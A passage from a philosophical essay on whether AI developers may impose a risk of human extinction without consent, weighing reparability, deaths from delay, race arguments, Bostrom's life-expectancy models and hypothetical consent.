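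### Exempting harms that someone can repair

In Steigleder's example, a woman reads a borrowed book over a cup of coffee. If she can afford to replace the book, she may do this without asking the owner, but not if it is a first edition with a personal dedication to the owner's grandfather. Reparability looks like a promising way to separate AI risk from everyday risks, because nobody could repair extinction. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm likewise holds that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm greater than anyone could realistically repair.

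But nobody can repair the death of a pedestrian either. Nozick saw that paying a dead man's estate does little for the dead man, so he suggested that people could sell the right to the payment while they are alive. If a man's estate would receive $10 million and his chance of death is one in a million, a company that buys many such rights might pay him nearly $10 for his. He then has some compensation for the risk, whether he dies or not. If the risk is extinction, the right is worth nothing, because the buyer could collect only after everyone, including the buyer, was dead.

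So the rule can allow driving if it requires only that somebody survive to pay compensation and support the victim's family. AI fails that requirement however small its estimated risk. The distinction isn't arbitrary, because survivors can also punish the culprit and change the rules. But it has little to do with the complaint of the person killed, who dies either way. And without an exemption for tiny risks, the rule would still forbid Häggström to cross the street.

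Another of Nozick's reasons for not allowing everything that people can pay for afterwards is that the fear it causes can go uncompensated. Suppose someone tells you that he may break your arm next month, and that if he does he will pay you $2,000, which fully covers the injury. You would probably spend the month jumping at noises, and if he then left you alone, you would get nothing for the fear. In the running example, everyone will most likely survive, and a promise to compensate only the injured would give nothing to people who had spent years afraid.

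### Requiring consent only for very large harms

Steigleder treats potentially catastrophic risks separately. He thinks people may not impose such a risk, even if it looks controllable, unless those affected consent or there is another sufficient reason. Driving and vaccination don't pose risks of this kind, but nuclear power probably does. This fits how people argue about nuclear power. Hansson observes that its supporters stress how small the risks are, while its opponents object to risking a calamity at all.

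A rule about size also covers the first atomic test, whose directors thought there was some chance of igniting the atmosphere. Many people who have no view about AI would say that the directors needed more than their own permission, which is a reply to critics who might suspect that the rule was designed just to catch AI. The reason for the rule is that the survivors of most disasters can stop the activity, as they could after a reactor accident, but after extinction no one would be left to stop it.

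This rule depends less on the estimate of AI risk than a probability cut-off does. Steigleder defines a risk as a "real or realistic possibility" of harm, so the street crossing presumably doesn't count. A developer who believes its work has even a 0.1% chance of killing everyone would have trouble calling that unrealistic. Someone who thinks AI extinction is science fiction can accept the rule and deny that it applies. The word "realistic" serves as a cut-off, but people can judge whether a harm is realistic by asking whether anyone has described a credible way for it to happen.

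The rule still allows some risks to be imposed without consent. Steigleder allows a lasting practice to impose large risks if it is the only way to prevent greater ones, provided that everyone's rights are better protected overall and the community helps those who are harmed. He may also allow a small risk to some people in an emergency, to save others from nearly certain harm, but not permanently. A developer might appeal to the first exception by arguing that AI will remove worse dangers. The developer would then need to show that nothing safer could remove them, and could not promise the victims any help if AI killed everyone.

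### Treating consent as a strong reason

McCarthy accepts the first premise almost unchanged. He thinks every risk of harm infringes a right, but that people may sometimes infringe rights. If you are away on holiday and a stranger suddenly needs a little of your medicine to save his life, he may take it, but he will owe you compensation. He may not take it for a small pleasure, or if you need it to save your own life. The more an infringement burdens the right-holder, the more good it must do to be permissible.

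McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. On this scale, a 10% chance of death is 100,000 times as heavy as the one-in-a-million chance that the Sunday driver imposes on Jones. The pleasure of a drive justifies the smaller risk. McCarthy thinks that no amount of good would normally justify a very high risk, such as exposing someone to intense radiation. It isn't clear whether 10% is in that range, and much depends on whether the benefit is more consumption or escaping a disease that would otherwise kill you.

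This approach has the advantage of not needing a cut-off. But it makes the difference between AI and driving a matter of degree, and the verdict can change whenever the odds are revised. Smith also objects that if making toast infringes your neighbour's rights, and the pleasure of eating it is enough to justify the infringement, rights don't seem to be worth much. One could reply that toast infringes no right while a 10% risk of death does, but one would then need one of the other rules to determine where the right begins.

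### What remains of consent, and of the objection

The driving argument refutes the claim that only consent can justify a risk of death, but it doesn't put the developer in the same position as the driver. Hansson still starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, and he thinks whatever overrides it must justify exposing each particular person. Steigleder puts the burden on whoever acts, because the person acting can choose whether to go ahead and the people exposed can't. Häggström wants AI companies to demonstrate before release that the risk is small. Drivers can point to a century of accident records, but a company whose own staff put the chance of catastrophe at 10% has no comparable evidence. People's refusal to consent gives the company a further reason to stop.

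Opponents of AI also need more than the objection that nobody asked them, because nobody asked them about coal or air travel either. They have to defend a claim specific to AI, such as that extinction is a realistic possibility or that developers can't control what they are building. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a billion could accept most of these rules and still see no need to ask for anyone's consent.

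Hansson's stalemate applies to blocking AI as well as to building it. If every available option carries some risk of death, a veto on AI also affects other people's chances of survival. For example, a patient whose only hope is a cure that AI might discover hasn't consented to go without it.

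## Deaths from delay and developers who would go ahead anyway

A patient who dies waiting for a cure can complain that nobody asked her before delaying it. Whether her complaint is as serious as that of someone killed by AI depends partly on the baseline, the situation against which we judge whether a person was made worse off. Every compensation test needs a baseline because it has to compare a person's situation with something. Consent tests need one too, because people need permission to make someone's situation worse but not to leave it alone, and we have to know what counts as leaving it alone.

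So far, the running example has used a world without the project as its baseline. Relative to that baseline, the project lowers each person's chance of survival by ten percentage points and gives them a 90% chance of tripled consumption. Because the developer is making this change, it has to ask for people's consent or compensate them.

If the baseline is instead that the project goes ahead, because developers are free to build what they like, then a ban takes away a 90% chance of tripled consumption and raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points. The outcomes and probabilities are the same as before, but stopping the developer now looks like withholding a benefit rather than preventing a loss. The ban's supporters therefore seem to be the ones who need permission.

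Suppose that if the developer holds back, a careless rival will launch a system with the same benefits and a 12% chance of killing everyone. If launching first would stop the rival, the project lowers everyone's risk from 12% to 10% and is a Pareto improvement.

Nozick's standard of full compensation compares how a person fares with how he would have fared without the act, which depends on what everyone else would have done. So we need some other reason to prefer one baseline. People who want to go ahead with AI have offered two reasons: that delay kills people too, and that rivals won't wait.

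### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). That is about 62 million a year. Bostrom, a philosopher, argues that there is no safe baseline, because without superintelligence people will go on dying and the species will still face other threats. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

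Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and describes extinction as a reshuffling of deaths that were going to happen anyway. He sees AI as the only plausible way to prevent those deaths. But every murder brings forward a death that was going to happen anyway. A thirty-year-old whom AI kills next year might lose fifty years of life, and that matters even if she would eventually have died.

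In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett, who favours acceleration, says he would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would not accept a decade's delay to cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die in the meantime.

At Bostrom's rate, about 620 million people die in a decade, so "nearly a billion" looks too high. But both of Barnett's conclusions still hold with the lower figure. Among eight billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths, far fewer than the 620 million who die in a decade. Ten points mean 800 million, far more than the 62 million who die in a year. If only deaths count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 points.

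This count generously assumes that AI would prevent all of those deaths. It also gives no weight to people not yet born.

Barnett doubts that delay would lower the risk much. Planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and he expects AI to become safer in the same way. That seems right for failures that people survive and can fix, but it doesn't apply to extinction.

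### Killing, failing to save and forbidding a rescue

Even if delay leads to millions of deaths, it doesn't follow that a delay needs the consent of the people who would die. Consent matters when a person has a claim that they can waive. Everyone has a claim not to be killed, but it is much less clear that everyone has a claim to have somebody build a machine that might cure them.

One of Barnett's critics argued in an online exchange that you can sue the factory whose carcinogen gave you cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before she would have found the cure. If every AI developer quit tomorrow because they were bored, hardly anyone would say they should have asked the world's patients first.

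Barnett replied that a government pause is nothing like a retirement. He argued that someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint from saving your life has harmed you, and so has a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine. The critic answered that a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, so force can't be the difference. The critic added that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist but gives the people she might have cured no grounds for complaint.

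The surgeon who walks out has already cut the patient open and taken charge of his care, so the patient has a claim on that surgeon in particular. No AI company has taken charge of the world's sick. But Barnett didn't see why it mattered whether anyone could sue. He conceded that he couldn't sue the policymakers, but said he would fight their regulations anyway, because deaths from delay would still be harms worth preventing. The critic then granted that a person who dies is harmed, but said the disease was responsible.

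Barnett is right that a ban is an act, since someone has to pass and enforce it. If you hold back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns, you can't excuse yourself by saying that the water killed the swimmer.

But suppose the lifeguard's only boat has a 10% chance of exploding and killing everyone on the beach. Holding him back now protects people who never agreed to the risk, and the swimmer's claim to a rescue doesn't seem to extend to putting their lives at risk. If you forcibly stop a surgeon from taking part of an unwilling donor's liver, the patient who needs it may die, but you haven't wronged that patient. So a ban can be an act that leads to deaths without being morally equivalent to killing.

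This reply depends on the danger being real. If AI posed no danger, a ban would stop the lifeguard for no reason. Barnett thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely, so he can consistently see a ban that way. He also objects that society can't be cautious without coercion, and he favours a presumption of liberty. But even people who share that presumption usually drop it when one person's freedom endangers another's life. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, will reject the distinction between killing and failing to save, and will compare the number of deaths instead.

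### Whether the two missing consents cancel

Suppose that sick people do have a claim to a cure. Then a pause needs their consent, a launch needs the consent of everyone it might kill, and nobody has obtained either. The two missing consents might seem to cancel out, which would leave only the outcomes to compare.

The claims would cancel only if they were equally strong. Most people will excuse someone who gives nothing to famine relief, but not someone who sends poisoned food. The dying patient's claim may still count for something, and if a long delay added almost no safety, it might be enough to justify going ahead. But it doesn't cancel the claim of a healthy person who doesn't want to be killed for the sake of a cure.

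Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out this conflict. A surgery patient decides for himself whether to risk death for a chance of recovery. A launch risks the lives of eight billion people, most of whom are not about to die. Bostrom himself points out that people who are old or sick should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper contains nothing about consent, and he thinks the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum.

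A vote on whether to launch now or wait would at least treat the patients and the healthy alike, because both would answer the same question. So the fact that nobody has consented to delay is as much a reason to ask people as it is to launch.

### Whether delay keeps the option open

More than 99% of the people alive today would still be alive after a one-year pause and could then decide to launch, but nobody could reconsider a launch that killed everyone. In a 2024 discussion in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, the commenter Emre Kaplan argued that the changes AI brings will very likely be irreversible, so it is worth taking more time to learn before training the most powerful systems. Kaplan thought that a 2% gain in the likelihood of a utopia mattered far more than getting there ten years sooner.

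Barnett replied that all actions are in a sense irreversible, and that the same caution would have meant delaying the Industrial Revolution. Another commenter answered that although the Industrial Revolution's success is easy to see in hindsight, it doesn't show that caution would have been wrong at the time.

Barnett is partly right, because death is as final for the 62 million people who die during a year's pause as it would be in an extinction. But the Industrial Revolution is a weak counterexample, because it had no realistic chance of killing everyone at once, and people who suffered from its factories could survive and reform them.

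The option to launch later might not stay open. Bostrom worries that a pause could become a permanent ban. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single dominant power or an international body controlled the timing. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses the opposite danger, that governments may later want to restrain AI and find they no longer can. So going ahead for now could also remove the option to restrain AI later, even if no catastrophe follows immediately.

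But these dangers are not equally final, since living people can repeal a ban. The claim that a pause keeps the option open is also stronger if the pause has an end date or ends once developers meet a stated safety standard.

### Carlsmith on the race

Many developers say they cannot ensure that nobody launches. A commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* observed that a single laboratory has little power to pause AI worldwide, so if it stops, others will probably build the technology instead. On this view, a developer is responsible only for its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what its rivals would have created anyway.

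In his November 2025 post, Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, despite thinking the technology might destroy humanity. He doesn't think Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have less capable AI systems solve the safety problem in a hurry, though people will struggle to check their work.

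Carlsmith therefore denies that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk. He thinks even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safety to improve. Bostrom's calculations of life expectancy, by contrast, often favour a shorter wait, or none.

The only viable justification Carlsmith sees for imposing this risk is that someone else might build superintelligence anyway. He adds that people can abuse this argument, for instance when they really just want to be "part of the action". He thinks the clear remedy in principle is to use coordination and enforcement to ensure nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. Ideally, he would deny both governments and private companies the power to impose this risk, though he is less sure this is feasible for governments.

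Carlsmith does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own. He says some of its competitors apparently intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint would not make them stop. This is his reply to the argument that the company should follow the policy it wants all its competitors to follow. A leading company can also do safety research on the strongest models and warn the public about what it finds. He thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, but he is less sure than he would like to be. He wants the company to be extremely vigilant about the risk it adds, and he thinks a time may come when it should drop out.

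Carlsmith was about to start work at Anthropic, so his favourable view of the company deserves some suspicion. The rest of his argument is more credible because it runs against Anthropic's commercial interest.

*Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that a safety-conscious laboratory should build the most powerful AI first so that it can set the norms for everyone else. If he is right, Anthropic's marginal risk could even be negative.

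### How small additions make up the whole risk

Suppose five developers each have a system ready to launch, and all five systems share a design flaw that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If the flaw is fatal, one launch is enough. Each developer can truthfully say that, given the other four launches, its own launch adds no risk. The five marginal risks sum to zero, even though the total risk is 10% and would disappear if none of them launched.

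If five developers' systems each carry an independent 10% risk of killing everyone, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Each developer adds 0.9^4 × 0.1, or about 6.6 percentage points, to the risk from the other four. These additions sum to about 33 points, so if each developer accepts responsibility only for the risk it adds, no one is responsible for the remaining eight points.

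Developers may even claim credit for reducing the risk. Suppose only the first launch matters, and each of five developers believes that its own system has a 10% chance of killing everyone while the others' systems have a 12% chance. Each can then sincerely say that launching first would lower the risk by two percentage points. They can't all be right, and even the safest developer would expose everyone to a risk that would not exist if all five stopped.

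The history of the AI companies looks a little like this. By Häggström's account, DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence to benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders acted partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI. Each new company could cite a rival to justify its own work, and then became a rival that others could cite.

If five soldiers shoot an innocent man at the same moment, and any one of the bullets would have killed him, no single soldier made a difference to whether he died, but nobody concludes that the soldiers did nothing wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. This suggests that the baseline for a compensation test should be the world in which none of the developers launches. Otherwise five developers could together create the whole risk and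 each owe nobody anything. Consent depends even less on what rivals do. A burglar doesn't have the owner's permission to break in tonight just because he knows another gang is coming tomorrow.

### If the rival might stop

Häggström accepts that "if we don't do it, then someone else will" helps to explain the companies' behaviour, but he denies that it excuses them. He compares acting on this reasoning to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

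In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines a country and its rival, either of which could rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if the country builds it and the rival doesn't, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. The marginal risk of the country's project therefore depends on what the rival intends to do. Building first lowers the chance of extinction by ten percentage points if the rival is certain to rush, but raises it by forty if the rival would hold back.

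Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the others do. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for someone selfish. If each side assumes the other will rush, both may rush for that reason alone. But Carlsmith grants that some competitors don't believe in the danger and would rush regardless.

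The race justification is most plausible against a competitor like that, especially if its victory would be terrible in other ways. *On extinction risk over time and AI* allows for risking extinction to avoid a worse fate, such as a permanent world tyranny, but leaves open whether such a fate is likely enough to justify the risk. Even then, a developer might refuse to take part. Carlsmith mentions one possible reason, that destroying humanity yourself is unacceptable even if someone else would do it anyway.

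The argument that rivals would go ahead anyway also justifies less than developers may think. Bostrom notes that the leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, though he thinks current leads are only a few months. A company three months ahead can't say that its rivals force it to launch today. It also can't use the race as a justification while lobbying against a workable rule that would stop its rivals too, because if it really would prefer that everyone stopped, it should be asking for that rule.

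## What a rational person would hypothetically accept

An AI developer can't ask eight billion people for their consent, but may claim to know what they would say. In *Risk and Consent*, the philosopher MacLean (1982) thought consent was the most promising way to justify a central authority's decisions about other people's risks. Because the authority can't get actual consent for such decisions, he turned to other kinds of consent and to what a reasonable person would agree to. Each of his three models of consent can justify more decisions than the one before, but is also more controversial.

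We can work out what people would agree to by looking at the risks they already take for money, calculating what a rational and self-interested person would choose, or asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they were.

### Risks people take for pay

Legislatures give agencies limited discretion to decide how much risk is acceptable. MacLean (1986), in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, asks how such an agency can appeal to the consent of the governed. One possible answer is to look at wages. Suppose a job pays $1,000 a year more than a similar job and carries an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death each year. Ten thousand workers would together receive an extra $10 million a year for a risk expected to kill one of them, so economists would put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. Regulators use a figure like this to put a money value on the deaths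 that a new rule would prevent.

At that rate, a 10% chance of death costs $1 million. In the running example, someone who consumes $50,000 a year and has 40 years left to live gets a 90% chance of an extra $100,000 a year. That chance is worth $3.6 million over her lifetime, so the project seems to pass easily.

But this calculation treats a 10% risk as a thousand small risks added together. By the same arithmetic, a worker who accepts $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 risk of death should accept $10 million for certain death. Almost nobody would, so wages for slightly dangerous jobs are weak evidence of what people would accept for a 10% risk.

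Wages also reflect the choices of people who took the job, not of those who turned it down. Workers are paid, while many people who bear a risk are not, so a miner's wage is poor evidence of what the miner's neighbour would accept for free. In *At Risk with No Benefit*, Waisman (2026) discusses people who breathe in a factory's pollution and may gain nothing meaningful from the factory.

### Bostrom's surgery patient

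Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes the strongest case that a self-interested person would accept a large risk from AI. He imagines a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient might live for several more months, but each day would add a small risk of a fatal heart attack. The operation might kill him, but if it works he will gain many healthy years. Whether he should have it, and when, depends on how he feels about risk, how much he cares about distant years and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

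Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in a similar position, because ageing will kill us if nothing else does.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If AI cured ageing, so that everyone died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, people could expect to live for about another 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

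(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

Bostrom said in an online discussion of the paper that he picked the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. The paper also considers a case in which AI adds only 20 years of life. The condition is then (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest risk worth taking falls to 33%.

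In the running example, the project triples consumption but doesn't extend lives. A 10% risk of immediate death reduces a life expectancy of 40 years to 36. A self-interested person would therefore refuse unless tripled consumption made each remaining year at least 11% better, which depends on how much extra wealth adds to her life. If the project also extended lives, an extra 4.4 years or so would by itself make up for the risk.

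### How fragile the 97% is

Most of the 1,400 years are far in the future, and many people care less about a distant year of life than about the next one. Economists represent this with a discount rate. At an annual rate of 3%, a year of life ten years from now counts about 74% as much as one today, and a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much.

With constant mortality, the discounted value of a person's remaining life is one divided by the sum of the annual death rate and the discount rate. The death rate is 1/40 without AI and 1/1,400 after a successful launch. Launching is then better than never launching if

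x < 1 − (1/1,400 + 0.03) / (1/40 + 0.03),

or about 44%. Bostrom doesn't state this figure, but it follows from his assumptions about mortality and his method of discounting. Even an endless life would raise the limit only to about 45%.

The first two limits in the table come from Bostrom's paper, and the others are calculations from the same formula.

| Remaining life expectancy after a successful launch | Annual discount rate | Highest risk worth taking |
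|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | None | 97% |
| 60 years | None | 33% |
| 1,400 years | 3% | 44% |
| 60 years | 3% | 15% |
| 60 years | 5% | 11% |

The 44% limit would rise to 72% if life after a successful launch were also twice as good as life now. But people dislike gambling with their lives, and Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. With his middle estimate of this aversion and no improvement in quality of life, the limit falls to about 35%.

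So the 97% figure is fragile, but opponents of a launch need to do more than point this out, because every limit in the table is above 10%. Even with a 3% discount rate, AI would need to add only about 11 years of life to make a 10% risk worthwhile for the average person. If she is selfish and expects to gain those years, she has a good reason to prefer launching to never launching.

She could also wait, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long. In his basic model, people die during each year of delay, but researchers also have more time to reduce the risk. With a starting risk of 10% and a prize of 1,400 years, an immediate launch is best under his formula unless research reduces the risk by more than about 20% a year. If research halved the risk every year, the best delay would be about 19 months, and the remaining risk would be 3.4%.

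Häggström is appalled that the paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a 95% risk. In the basic model, this happens only if research reduces the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, so waiting would make the launch little safer.

In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study that system. The best strategy in these models is often to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and adds that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. A developer that launched a system as soon as it was ready could rarely cite these results in its defence.

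### What the calculation leaves out

A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that a failed launch would prevent all later generations from living, which no failed operation does. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. This is a reasonable way to find out what is in people's self-interest, but most people aren't purely self-interested.

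Another commenter tested how much this matters, using a starting risk of 20% and research that reduced it by 10% a year. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is then after eight months, which gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. With the same sacrifice, every launch date in Bostrom's basic timing table became at least four years later.

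So a little concern for the future can greatly change the answer. But the sacrifice wouldn't fall evenly. In the model, about a quarter of the people now alive would die during those 11 years, and they might consider their own loss greater than a tenth.

Bostrom thinks people's concerns for each other roughly cancel out. An old woman may want a delay for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry for hers. Häggström replies that he also cares about people who don't exist yet, and nobody in the model wants to hurry on their behalf.

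Häggström's larger complaint is that the model measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. Suppose you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. Häggström doubts that they would say 95%, 20% or even 1%. He thinks they would more likely dismiss the question as crazy. He calls it paternalism to gamble with people's lives on the grounds that they are confused about what they really want.

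His prediction is a guess, and people might answer differently if they were dying or had thought about the question for longer. But it rightly places the burden of proof on those who argue that people would accept the risk. People's actual attitudes to long life and danger are part of the evidence, and many people show little interest in living for centuries.

The model also gives everyone the same benefit. A commenter on Bostrom's paper imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and almost everyone would bear the risk without benefiting. Others objected that the worst outcome might not be death, since a few people who controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A rational person would have to count that possibility, and it could make her refuse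 a risk she would accept if death were the worst outcome.

One commenter compared two deals. In the first, a launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life. In the second, it is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give each survivor 1,400 years. Each person has the same prospects in both deals, so the deals are equal under the simple model. But almost everyone would find the second deal horrifying. The commenter argued that the first is even worse if we care at all about future generations, because in the second the survivors can have children.

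A parallel version of the running example replaces the project with a machine that is certain to kill 800 million people, chosen by lot, and triple the consumption of the other 7.2 billion. Someone who looks only at her own prospects and accepts the original project has to accept this machine too.

Bostrom replied that he had never meant the model to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable", only that, on its stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. He added that the lottery leaves people with very unequal outcomes, and that killing part of the population might differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue. The deals do differ in inequality, but equal treatment does little to make extinction more acceptable. The distinction between killing and allowing is a better defense for a government that declines to ban AI than for the developer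 who launches it.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

A rich and healthy 30-year-old and a poor man dying of cancer would want different things from AI, and each might defend a rule that suited him. To remove this bias, the philosopher John Rawls proposed the original position, in which people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, the choosers act as trustees for particular people but don't know facts about them that are morally irrelevant to the choice. A trustee can't favour the chief executive of an AI company or a farmer in Malawi if she doesn't know which of them she represents.

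The economist John Harsanyi had already used a similar idea. He thought a rational chooser who didn't know who she was should assume an equal chance of being anyone, and so pick whatever gave people the highest average wellbeing. Everyone in the running example faces the same risk of death, so the veil affects only the value of the prize. Tripled consumption means far more to a subsistence farmer than to a millionaire, and there are many more poor people than millionaires. Harsanyi's chooser accepts the project if tripling consumption would make the average life more than 11% better.

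Hypothetical consent can commit people to risks they would sensibly refuse for themselves. Suppose a launch carries a 10% risk of killing everyone and otherwise adds five years to each life. An 80-year-old with eight years left could then expect 11.7 years, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left could expect only 58.5. Someone with an equal chance of being either would accept, because the average rises from 34 to 35.1 years. The 20-year-old has apparently given hypothetical consent to a gamble that shortens her expected life.

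Bostrom's calculation has the same feature. His figure of 40 years is an average over the world's population and is wrong for most individuals. Someone could use it if she didn't know her age, but otherwise she has no selfish reason to. The calculation therefore fits Harsanyi's chooser better than it fits a surgery patient deciding about her own life.

Rawls rejected Harsanyi's rule. He thought people behind the veil should follow maximin, which means choosing the option that would leave them best off if they ended up in its worst position. If we compare a world where everyone has died with one where people carry on as now, maximin rules out the launch however small the risk and however large the possible benefit.

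Harsanyi thought it was absurd to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. He imagined someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that she could reach in time only by plane. Because planes sometimes crash, she would have to take the bad job under maximin. Rawls could answer that this example doesn't fit the special circumstances to which he limited the rule. In those circumstances, people can't rely on the probabilities, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and face outcomes they could hardly accept. An extinction-level risk from AI fits this description much better, although someone who is starving or seriously ill has no secure minimum to protect.

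That exception could even make maximin favour the launch. The worst-off person today may be a child who will die in pain next week. The launch could kill her a few days sooner, but it might also save her. If we compare individual positions instead of whole worlds, it isn't clear that maximin forbids the launch. Bostrom similarly finds that a less extreme principle, giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off, generally favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and often can't wait.

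Rawls also used the veil for a different purpose, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an agreement on the basic terms of cooperation among members of an ongoing society. A single gamble that might end the society is a strange thing to put to people in that position. Even if the question is fair, two people behind the same veil can disagree about it, so a developer who says that people would accept the risk from behind a veil of ignorance must also explain why they should reason like Harsanyi.

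### Why agreement in theory is not permission

Even if all these problems were solved and every rational person would accept the launch, it wouldn't follow that a developer may go ahead.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that an actual contract gives people a reason to keep to its terms even if they later regret them, but a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday you didn't know what your painting was worth and would have sold it to me for $100 if I had offered. On Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. The fact that you would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle me to buy it for $100 on Wednesday.

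The painting's owner is entitled to refuse a price that it would be rational to accept, even if she is fully informed, because the painting is hers. This is a problem for a defender of hypothetical consent who says that she would have agreed only out of ignorance, whereas Bostrom's surgery patient knows the odds.

Medicine is even stricter about this. MacLean, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, write that informed consent separates life-saving surgery from "felonious assault with a deadly weapon". Suppose a surgeon's patient needs a bypass. She correctly judges that any rational person in his condition would agree, so she drugs his tea and operates without asking. The operation succeeds and he lives another thirty years, but she has still wronged him, because he was awake and she could have asked.

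A surgeon may operate at once on a patient who arrives unconscious after a car crash, because he would presumably agree, he can't be asked, and he will die if she waits. But if he is carrying a signed card that refuses blood transfusions, she can't override it on the grounds that most rational people would want a transfusion.

A developer facing eight billion people falls somewhere between these two cases. It can't get an answer from everyone, but it or a government could ask a great many adults through surveys or votes. A launch is also rarely so urgent that it has to happen before anyone can be asked. People will die while others are being consulted, but this is a reason to ask quickly.

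There is also practical evidence against guessing what people would accept. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them consistently underestimated how reluctant they were to trade away time. The study supports Bostrom's point that old people value their remaining years, but it also shows that people can misjudge what a patient would choose even when they are responsible for deciding for her. An AI company has to guess for billions of strangers, and it profits if it concludes that they would accept the risk.

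### What hypothetical consent can still show

Some philosophers think Dworkin's objection goes too far, since it seems to matter a great deal that the unconscious patient would have agreed. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains this by separating two things people value: sovereignty, which is having the final say over your own life, and non-alienation, which is living in a way that fits your deepest commitments. Operating on the unconscious patient can respect his commitments even though he has no say, but drugging the conscious patient's tea takes away his say, however well the operation fits his commitments.

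By the same reasoning, even a perfect argument that people would accept the risk can't replace their decision. At most, it could show that the launch fits what they care about, and it would have to do so for the particular people at risk. A calculation about someone who wants to live for 1,400 years doesn't represent a devout woman who has made peace with death and wants her grandchildren to inherit the Earth.

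If the unconscious patient would agree to the operation because he wants to live, his wish to live seems to justify it, and his imagined agreement adds little. Imagining his agreement is still a useful check on whether the surgeon has considered his reasons or only her own. For AI, this check leads to the question of whether anyone could reasonably reject the risk, which doesn't require pretending that they have agreed to it.

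Hypothetical consent is also more useful for ruling projects out than for approving them. Suppose a project offers a comfortable person only more consumption, and even a selfish, well-informed version of her would refuse a 10% risk of death for it. The developer can't say that she is irrational, or that she would accept the risk if she understood the technology. Carlsmith thinks even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years, which is an objection of this kind. If he is right, a developer who launches now fails even a test that leaves out future generations and everyone's right to be asked.

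If a rational person would accept a risk, the argument for accepting it should be presented to the person who has to decide. A surgeon is supposed to tell a patient his chances with and without an operation, and whether it would be safer to wait, but the patient may still refuse. Bostrom's models could help people think about AI in the same way, particularly those who have considered the danger of a launch but not the deaths that continue without one.

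## The Kaldor-Hicks test when nobody survives

A developer who can't show that people would accept the risk may instead claim that AI's gains are large enough to compensate for its losses. A policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, which dates from 1939, if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. The test is very useful to governments because most roads, dams and trade deals leave somebody worse off. It would be even more useful to an AI developer if imposing a risk of extinction could pass it.

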